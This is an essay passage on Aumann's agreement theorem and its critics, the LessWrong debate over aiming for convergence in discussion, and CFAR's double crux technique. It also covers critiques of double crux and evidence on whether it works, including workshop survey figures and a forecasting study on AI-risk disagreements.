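Wei Dai learned the theorem's mathematics to explain it to other readers, and came to think the theorem was less useful than he had supposed. In *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement* (2009), he argued that common knowledge is a much stricter requirement than it sounds. Each person has to know the other's information partition, a complete account of the situations the other can and can't tell apart.

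In Finney's example of the two coins, Ben can interpret Ann's 0.5 only because he knows that she has seen coin 1 and nothing else. If she might also have heard a rumour about coin 2, the same number could mean several things. With ordinary opinions, we nearly always lack this knowledge of what the other person has seen or heard. If a friend says that a new restaurant has a 70% chance of failing, you can't tell from the number whether they know the owner or once read an article about restaurants.

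The obvious way for two people to achieve common knowledge is to tell each other everything they know, but then Aumann's theorem isn't needed to explain why they agree. They could instead keep exchanging probabilities, but each would have to work out what the other had seen, while knowing that the other was doing the same. One mistake would spoil every later step. Wei Dai thought it "wildly implausible" that people could do this except in very simple cases. Even honest people with the same priors may therefore go on disagreeing because they have too much to tell each other.

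A commenter cited Aaronson's result to show that people needn't exchange everything they know, and added that people in a dispute are usually certain that they disagree and that the other person knows it too. If the question is too complicated for them to work out, the commenter argued, each should admit to not knowing what to believe. They might still have to act on different guesses, but neither would have good reason to think their own guess was better. Wei Dai replied that this made intuitive sense and that he couldn't remember any post recommending it. This advice is easier to follow than the modesty argument, because people have to become less confident but don't have to settle on the same probability.

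Aaronson tried to justify the assumption that people know each other's partitions. In his model, a full description of a possible world includes what everyone in it believes, so anyone who can list the worlds also knows how each person's beliefs depend on the evidence. This works as mathematics, but it seems to require each person's brain to hold a model of another brain as big as itself. Aaronson left that puzzle unsolved, though he thought only a small part of anyone's brain is relevant to a given conversation.

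The philosopher Harvey Lederman found further requirements in the proof that Aumann's summary of the theorem leaves out. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2014), lists four things that must themselves be common knowledge:

- which prior the two people share
- that both revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule
- that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it
- that both revise their beliefs only on information that is true

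Lederman shows that natural ways of weakening any one of these allow people to agree to disagree. In his examples, the people share a prior, follow Bayes' rule, know what they know and learn only truths. They also have common knowledge of each other's probabilities for some claim, yet those probabilities differ. But they lack common knowledge that all the conditions hold. For example, Ben may have the same prior as Ann, but if he isn't sure of this, he can attribute her opinion to an unusual prior instead of to something she has seen.

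A common argument for the shared prior, which Aumann made, is that rational people with the same information should believe the same things. Lederman points out that this gives people a reason to share a prior, but no reason to know which prior they share. He wanted a theory on which people can rationally disagree even after decades of scientific debate or a long and sincere jury discussion. He set aside the possible reply that such people aren't rational.

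Cowen and Hanson answered such objections by arguing that small doubts allow only small disagreements. That helps if John is 99% sure that Mary is sincere and heard him correctly, but much less in a dispute about politics or religion, where people have large doubts about each other's priors, reasoning and honesty.

### Whether to aim for agreement

Yudkowsky warned in 2006 that people who aim for agreement may reach it without getting closer to the truth. The question came up again on LessWrong in 2023, when Duncan Sabien published guidelines for rational discussion. One advised readers to "aim for convergence on truth" and to behave as if the other person were doing the same.

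Zack Davis (2023), in *Aiming for Convergence Is Like Discouraging Betting*, compared discussion with a prediction market, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as probabilities. Suppose the market gives an 85% chance of rain on Saturday, so a share that pays a dollar if Saturday is dry costs 15 cents. A trader who thinks the chance of rain is 80% values the share at 20 cents, and if she buys enough shares, the market's estimate falls to 80%. Prices become more accurate because traders look for prices they think are wrong, and none of them needs to aim for agreement. Davis thought people should likewise enter a debate when they have something to add that the others have missed.

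Davis also noted that LessWrong's readers admire betting, even though ideal Bayesians with a common prior would never bet against each other. He concluded that copying the agreement of ideal reasoners doesn't make people more like them, and that it is better to clarify a real disagreement than to move towards a fake agreement.

In *On “aiming for convergence on truth”*, a contributor called gjm replied that Davis had misread the guideline. gjm listed several goals a person might have in an argument, including winning, learning, teaching, persuading an audience and simply reaching agreement. He took Sabien to be recommending learning and teaching, with agreement as a likely result. Sabien's text supports this reading, since he warns against trying to converge with the other person and recommends that both try to see more of what is true. On this reading, the trader in Davis's example fits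 the guideline well enough. She disagrees with the market at first, but her bets bring the two closer together.

Davis had also argued that if you disagree with someone, you must think something is wrong with how they reason. gjm imagined having what looks like a proof of a theorem, then hearing that the mathematician Terence Tao has proved the opposite. He might reasonably think it 70% likely that the mistake was his own and 25% likely that it was Tao's. Even if he checked his work until he was 95% sure Tao was wrong, he would still think Tao an honest and skilful mathematician who had made a rare slip.

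None of the three men thought people should seek agreement for its own sake. They differed over whether it matters if the other person is trying to cooperate. Davis thought he could judge an argument on its merits whatever the speaker's motives were. gjm answered with the example of two people debating theoretical physics in front of an audience that can't follow the calculations. One does the work carefully, while the other argues loosely but is more persuasive. The audience sides with the second, so the first has little reason to be careful next time. Davis's analogy was a prediction market, which avoids this problem because a bet on the weather is eventually settled by the weather itself. He acknowledged that most interesting disputes can't be settled this way, so the analogy is weakest for the arguments people most want to resolve.

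### Agreement that people don't notice

Another LessWrong contributor, tailcalled (2023), argued in *Aumann-agreement is common* that people already reach Aumann agreement all the time. He pointed out that in the theorem, two people disagree whenever they give different probabilities to something, even if one of them has never thought about it. On holiday in Norway, for example, he and his wife "disagreed" with a ferry company about its sailing times until they read its website and adopted the company's opinion. A railway's website was still wrongly offering seats on a train to Bergen when someone told them that the line was flooded and the train would be cancelled, so they looked for a flight.

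In cases like these, one person has information that the other lacks, and the listener trusts the speaker, so the disagreement ends almost before anyone notices it. Disagreements that last are mostly between people who have reason to distrust each other, as in politics. tailcalled argued that people call only the lasting kind "disagreements" and then wrongly conclude that the theorem never applies. A reader who had once taken the lack of Aumann agreement as a sign that people are irrational later said the post had changed their mind.

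The post is right that people rely on each other's word far more than they realise, as when they look up a ferry timetable. But Hanson and Finney offered their advice for a very different situation, in which two experts have heard each other's arguments and remain unconvinced. Everyday reliance on other people's word doesn't make that advice easier to follow.

Davis returned to the subject in January 2026. Sabien had argued in 2025 that people who expect good treatment tend to receive it, and that Davis didn't understand how discussion works when people trust each other. Davis replied that trust between friends is a poor model for finding out what is true. If you tell him at a bus stop that the bus is due in six minutes according to the timetable, he believes you because your report is good evidence, just as a barometer reading is, and neither of you is doing the other a favour.

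Davis accepted that people settle such questions without noticing. But he inferred that when a disagreement lasts and each side can predict what the other will say next, at least one of them is behaving as if they had some goal other than the truth. Much as Cowen and Hanson had, he called such disagreements dishonest even if nobody is consciously lying.

He thought that cooperation could make these disagreements worse. For example, Jade and Ruby might look at a series of grey objects. Jade mistakes a fifth of them for green, and Ruby mistakes a fifth of them for red. If each accepts the other's view whenever the other protests, they will conclude that a fifth are green and a fifth are red. They will then agree completely but be further from the truth than either was at the start. To get the right answer, they would have to keep disagreeing and check the objects against a colour chart.

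Several commenters thought that Davis was too quick to blame dishonesty. One pointed out that two honest people won't agree about bus times if one of them wrongly believes that the other lies about them. Another said that people he respects often keep disagreeing because it would take too long to share all their evidence, or because some of it is secret. A third objected that Aumann's theorem describes where a conversation ends but doesn't show that people can get there efficiently. Others observed that people may disagree about what counts as evidence, and that reporting your beliefs honestly is already a form of cooperation.

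The commenters' examples show that a lasting disagreement isn't enough to prove that anyone is dishonest, even in Davis's broad sense. They don't show that bias is rare, and Davis's warning about Jade and Ruby holds either way. The comment about the time it takes to share evidence is close to what Wei Dai concluded in 2009. LessWrong's wiki similarly says that the community's interest in Aumann agreement has declined because people would have to exchange too much background information to reach it.

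## What is double crux, and does it settle disagreements?

Double crux is a method in which two people who disagree look for an underlying belief that would decide the matter for both of them. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit, developed it for workshops on clearer thinking. As interest in Aumann agreement waned on LessWrong, double crux largely replaced it as advice for people who disagree.

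### How CFAR came to teach it

CFAR has existed since 2012. In *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, Yudkowsky's colleague Anna Salamon (2016) wrote that CFAR wanted to improve how people think together as well as alone, particularly in the small groups working on threats to humanity's survival. According to the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, she also announced that Julia Galef would start a spin-off, Convergence, to host double crux conversations between effective altruists and people in technology and academia.

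Duncan Sabien, who later wrote the discussion guidelines that Davis criticised, joined CFAR in October 2015. He wrote the *CFAR Handbook* for workshop participants in 2016, and it became public in 2020. In its chapter *Double Crux*, he names Aumann's theorem as one of the ideas behind the technique, along with research on why people become defensive. He takes the theorem to suggest that when two people disagree, either they are reasoning differently or one has information the other lacks. He admits that CFAR's attempt to extend such ideas to every kind of disagreement rests on informal theories.

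Sabien has said that CFAR was already teaching double crux when he arrived, although people usually date it to 2016. His essay explaining it publicly, *Double Crux*, appeared on LessWrong on 29 November 2016, but the copy now on the site is dated 2 January 2017. The essay's subtitle has also changed, from "A Strategy for Resolving Disagreement" to the more modest "A Strategy for Mutual Understanding".

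### How the technique works

Suppose you believe some claim A. Another of your beliefs, B, is a crux for A if you would stop believing A if you stopped believing B. B is a double crux if the person who disagrees with you about A also disagrees about B, and would accept A if they came to believe B. So whichever way B turns out, one of you has to change your mind about A.

Sabien thinks double crux requires certain attitudes. Both people need enough humility to take seriously that they might be wrong. They should assume good faith and accept that they would probably believe much the same as the other person if they had had the same experiences. They also have to think that almost any well-defined question, such as how many grasshoppers are alive right now, has a true answer, even if nobody can find it. And they need to be curious about the truth, or at least about how the other person sees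 things.

The handbook gives five steps:

1. Find a disagreement. A difference in confidence will do, as when one person gives a claim 60% and the other gives it 90%.
2. Make the disagreement concrete by defining terms and choosing a test case. It is easier to decide whether you should have said hello to Steve yesterday than whether you should be more outgoing.
3. Look for a double crux. The two people can list their own cruxes separately and compare them, or say aloud what would change their minds.
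4. Imagine that B is true, then that it is false, and notice any doubt about whether your view of A would really change.
5. Repeat the process, if necessary looking for a crux beneath B, until you reach something that you can look up or test.

Sabien's main example is about school uniforms. Suppose Ann thinks that middle school students should wear them and Ben thinks they shouldn't. Ann finds that her view depends on her belief that uniforms soften class distinctions, because rich and poor students can no longer judge each other by their clothes. If this were false, she would stop supporting uniforms. Ben considers the belief wishful thinking, but he would support uniforms if it were true.

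They have found a double crux, but it is too vague to check, so they look for something more specific. Ann predicts that uniforms would halve bullying, but realises as she says it that she doesn't believe it, though she does expect less open bullying. Ben expects no change. Provided both accept that schools should have uniforms if and only if uniforms reduce bullying, they are now arguing about a fact. They could compare the amount of bullying in schools before and after uniforms were introduced.

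Neither has changed their mind about uniforms yet, but Sabien would say that they have already won, because they accept the same if-then statements. He sees progress even when two people run out of time before finding a double crux, or settle B and discover that one person's view of A hasn't moved, because he thinks they will still understand each other better. This is reasonable advice for a conversation, but it makes the technique hard to evaluate, since people can say that it worked without having resolved anything.

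### Exchanging reasons instead of conclusions

Aumann's Bayesians tell each other only their probabilities, which Wei Dai thought people could seldom interpret. In double crux, you ask what the other person's opinion is based on. The two people don't need a common prior or any calculations, and neither has to move toward the other's opinion merely because they disagree. Ann, for example, stops supporting uniforms only if one of her own reasons fails.

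Double crux reverses the usual roles in an argument. Sabien observes that people who want to win have a motive to hide what their beliefs depend on, perhaps by burying the real reason in a list of eleven, so their opponents waste time attacking points that don't matter. A CFAR staff member who signs as Dan explained that someone looking for cruxes is mostly trying to change their own mind, which they understand far better than the other person does. In a 2008 post about true rejections, Yudkowsky had asked people to examine their own reasons in much the same way, and double crux turned that advice into a joint exercise.

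The main lesson Hanson and Finney drew from the theorem was to treat the other person's opinion as evidence, but double crux has no separate step for this. If Ben has run schools for thirty years, Ann has some reason to doubt her view even if he can't explain his. She can still take his opinion into account by treating expert opinion as a crux. In one of Dan's examples, a woman would drop her idea for a company if five friends with good judgement all advised against it.

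### When to use it

Sabien defends the assumption of good faith by comparing people to marbles. If 70% of the marbles in a bag are black, you do best by guessing black every time, and you will be right 70% of the time. If you instead guessed white on a random 30% of draws, you would be right only 58% of the time. He thinks you should likewise assume that each new person means well unless you have clear evidence that they don't. In the marble example, however, both kinds of mistake are equally bad, whereas trusting a swindler usually does more harm than doubting an honest stranger.

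Davis warned in 2020 against seeking double cruxes with a partner whose beliefs do not track the truth. His extreme case was a rock with a message painted on it, which gives you no reason to doubt yourself when you disagree with it, because the words would be there whether or not they were true. A sincere person can still resemble the rock on some subjects. Double crux gives some protection against such partners when it leads to a fact that both people can check, but not while you still have to trust what the partner reports.

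It also matters whether the other person has agreed to take part. Sabien warns that if someone is already angry with you, a suggestion to discuss the reasons for your beliefs will sound like a trap. In that case he recommends explaining your own reasons first and asking what the other person sees that you don't.

Dan listed the kinds of disagreement he thought double crux suited best, such as housemates disagreeing about whether to have music at a dinner party, or a company's founders disagreeing about whether to concentrate on improving their product. The people in his examples will act on the answer, can't look it up, and each know something useful that the other doesn't. Most of them haven't yet worked out exactly why they believe what they do.

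A reader of the handbook described a discussion among several people who practised double crux about whether a surgeon was operating correctly. None of them knew any medicine, and they kept searching their own beliefs for a crux when they should have opened a textbook.

### Do most beliefs have a crux?

In October 2017, Gregory Lewis, who also defended a strong form of modesty that year, published a critique of double crux on LessWrong. His main objection was that disagreements between reasonable people rarely depend on one underlying belief. Lewis doubts that God exists, for example, and thinks the amount of evil in the world is important evidence against it. If someone showed him that this argument fails, he would still doubt, because he has other reasons. A believer who came to accept the argument might likewise still believe in God.

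One person's crux may not be the other's. Lewis had bet money with the researcher Carl Shulman on whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was doing good work. Lewis expected to think much better of the institute if he lost. But if Shulman lost, he might have other grounds for his favourable opinion.

Lewis preferred what he had seen good philosophers do. They each offer their strongest considerations, start with the ones most likely to change somebody's confidence, and move on when a topic stops being productive. No consideration has to matter to both of them or be decisive. If one of them hasn't heard of an important argument, they may stop to read about it. Lewis suspected that double crux gets credit for the cooperative attitudes that go with it, which people could adopt without looking for cruxes.

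He also proposed a test. If you would give up A on learning that B is false, you can't consistently be more confident of A than of B:

P(A) ≤ P(B)

Suppose someone is 90% sure that raising taxes would be bad, and says their crux is whether it would cause a recession, which they think is 60% likely. That leaves a 40% chance of no recession, so they should think there is at least a 40% chance that raising taxes would not be bad. They should therefore be at most 60% sure that it would be bad.

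Dan thought that being a crux is a matter of degree, which loosens the limit but doesn't remove it. If learning that there would be no recession would lower the person's confidence only to 50%, their current confidence could be at most 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%, which is still below 90%. Lewis offered to bet, at odds of five to one in the other side's favour, that more than a quarter of the cruxes named by people who know the technique would break his rule. The experiment would be easy to run, since people would only have to write down two probabilities.

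Eli Tyre, who had done the most work on double crux at CFAR over the previous year, agreed with much of this. He wrote that he was "fully aware that Double Crux is hard to use successfully", and that most of the complete resolutions he could recall were between CFAR staff. He was not convinced it was the best method, and he more often used one that required nothing of the other person. But he thought cruxes were more common than Lewis supposed, especially when two people with similar goals disagree about what to do.

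Tyre argued that many pieces of evidence can depend on one assumption that nobody thinks to mention. Textbooks, school experiments and the authority of science may all support your belief that objects fall with an acceleration of about 9.8 metres per second squared. If you learned that you were on the moon, all of this evidence would remain true, but it would no longer support your belief about what happens when you drop something. In a real case he described, two people disagreed about opening a country's borders, and one was startled to learn that the other expected hardly any more immigrants to come. The number of extra immigrants was a double crux, and they settled it with published statistics and a rough estimate.

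Sabien defended double crux by arguing that most people adopt a belief quite suddenly, often for one main reason, and collect other justifications afterwards, rather than carefully weighing many considerations. He accepted that LessWrong's readers might benefit less than the average workshop participant, because they try harder to base their beliefs on several reasons. Lewis argued that if careful thinkers seldom have cruxes, someone who finds one should wonder whether they are giving one consideration too much weight. He worried that two people who settle their crux may become more confident in a badly supported belief.

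Another defender suggested that people with a dozen reasons could discuss whichever one would shift their opinion most. Lewis didn't object, but pointed out that this was no longer double crux. He also noticed that CFAR's staff disagreed about the basic idea, since Sabien thought a belief often has one crux while Dan thought it typically has many.

Aumann's theorem doesn't guarantee that double cruxes exist, though *Training regime day 9 double crux*, a LessWrong guide to the technique, suggests that it "sort of" does, given some assumptions. The theorem guarantees only that the two people's final probabilities will match. Two Bayesians could reach agreement by combining twenty small pieces of evidence, none of which would have changed either person's mind alone. The guide allows a crux to be a combination of several beliefs, which makes cruxes easier to find but much harder to check.

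### The evidence that it works

Most of the evidence comes from people who teach or have learned the technique. According to the guide, CFAR instructors said they had always found a double crux when they looked for one, though it sometimes took more than five hours. Few people will argue about anything for that long, so this is weak evidence about ordinary disagreements. Sabien said that of several hundred people who had learned double crux at workshops, far more had found it useful than had struggled with it.

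Lewis replied that practitioners of alternative medicine can also produce thousands of satisfied customers. He thought such testimony should carry little weight even with CFAR itself, because the instructors were judging their own product and many participants had paid a good deal to attend and had enjoyed the company. He had also read two published conversations that others had cited as examples, one involving gjm, and could not find a double crux in either.

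Dan replied to Lewis with some figures from the workshops. Participants had paired off, chosen a disagreement and tried the technique for about 20 minutes, with staff available to help. Of the 124 people who answered a questionnaire, 49% said they had found a double crux. They rated the conversation's value at an average of 7.8 out of 10.

| Participants | Number | Average value of the conversation |
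|---|---|---|
| Found a double crux | 61 | 8.08 |
| Did not find one | 63 | 7.56 |
| Easily found an interesting disagreement | 86 | 8.14 |
| Had difficulty finding one | 38 | 7.08 |

Sabien had told Lewis that he would value the technique highly if people could find double cruxes in 40% to 70% of disagreements, and would lean toward dropping it at 10% to 25%. The workshop figure meets his standard, although it depends on beginners recognising a double crux. But people who found one rated their conversations only half a point higher than those who didn't, while people who started with an interesting disagreement rated theirs about one point higher than those who hadn't. The questionnaire had no question about whether anyone had changed their mind or become more accurate.

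The closest thing to a controlled test was an informal comparison at one workshop. Tyre and a colleague taught double crux to half the participants, while Sabien talked to the other half about how conversations go wrong and what a good one looks like. Sabien reported that the double crux group did noticeably better at resolving disagreements afterwards. But only that group had learned to turn a dispute into specific predictions, and he acknowledged that this might explain the result. He gave no figures, and the people who judged the outcome had a stake in it. The handbook says the technique "has yet to receive formal study", and nobody appears to have published a controlled trial of it since.

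A study by the Forecasting Research Institute provides evidence about searching for cruxes more generally. In 2022 the institute ran a tournament that revealed large disagreements between subject experts and generalist forecasters about the main threats to humanity. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up with 22 people from both groups who disagreed about how much danger AI poses over the next century. In April and May 2023 they discussed the question at length and tried to identify the cruxes of their disagreement.

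The journalist Dylan Matthews reported that the participants' beliefs did not change dramatically, despite much new information and contrary opinion. The subtitle of the journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025), refers to the "limits" of such collaboration. The study did not test CFAR's technique, and people can identify a good crux long before any evidence settles it, especially when the question is about the next hundred years. By Sabien's standard, participants who learned what they really disagreed about would have made progress. But the study gives little support to the hope that well-informed people will agree once they have explained their reasons.

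### Later use

Tyre told Lewis in 2017 that most of double crux's value came from using parts of it in ordinary conversation, such as asking yourself what would change your mind. He thought the workshop class on double crux was most valuable for spreading the word "crux", because people who share a word for what would change their minds can bring it up in conversation. Tyre published a description of the basic double crux pattern in 2020. LessWrong users organised a meetup to practise the technique in August 2022, and a post on the site announced a Double Crux Bot in January 2024.
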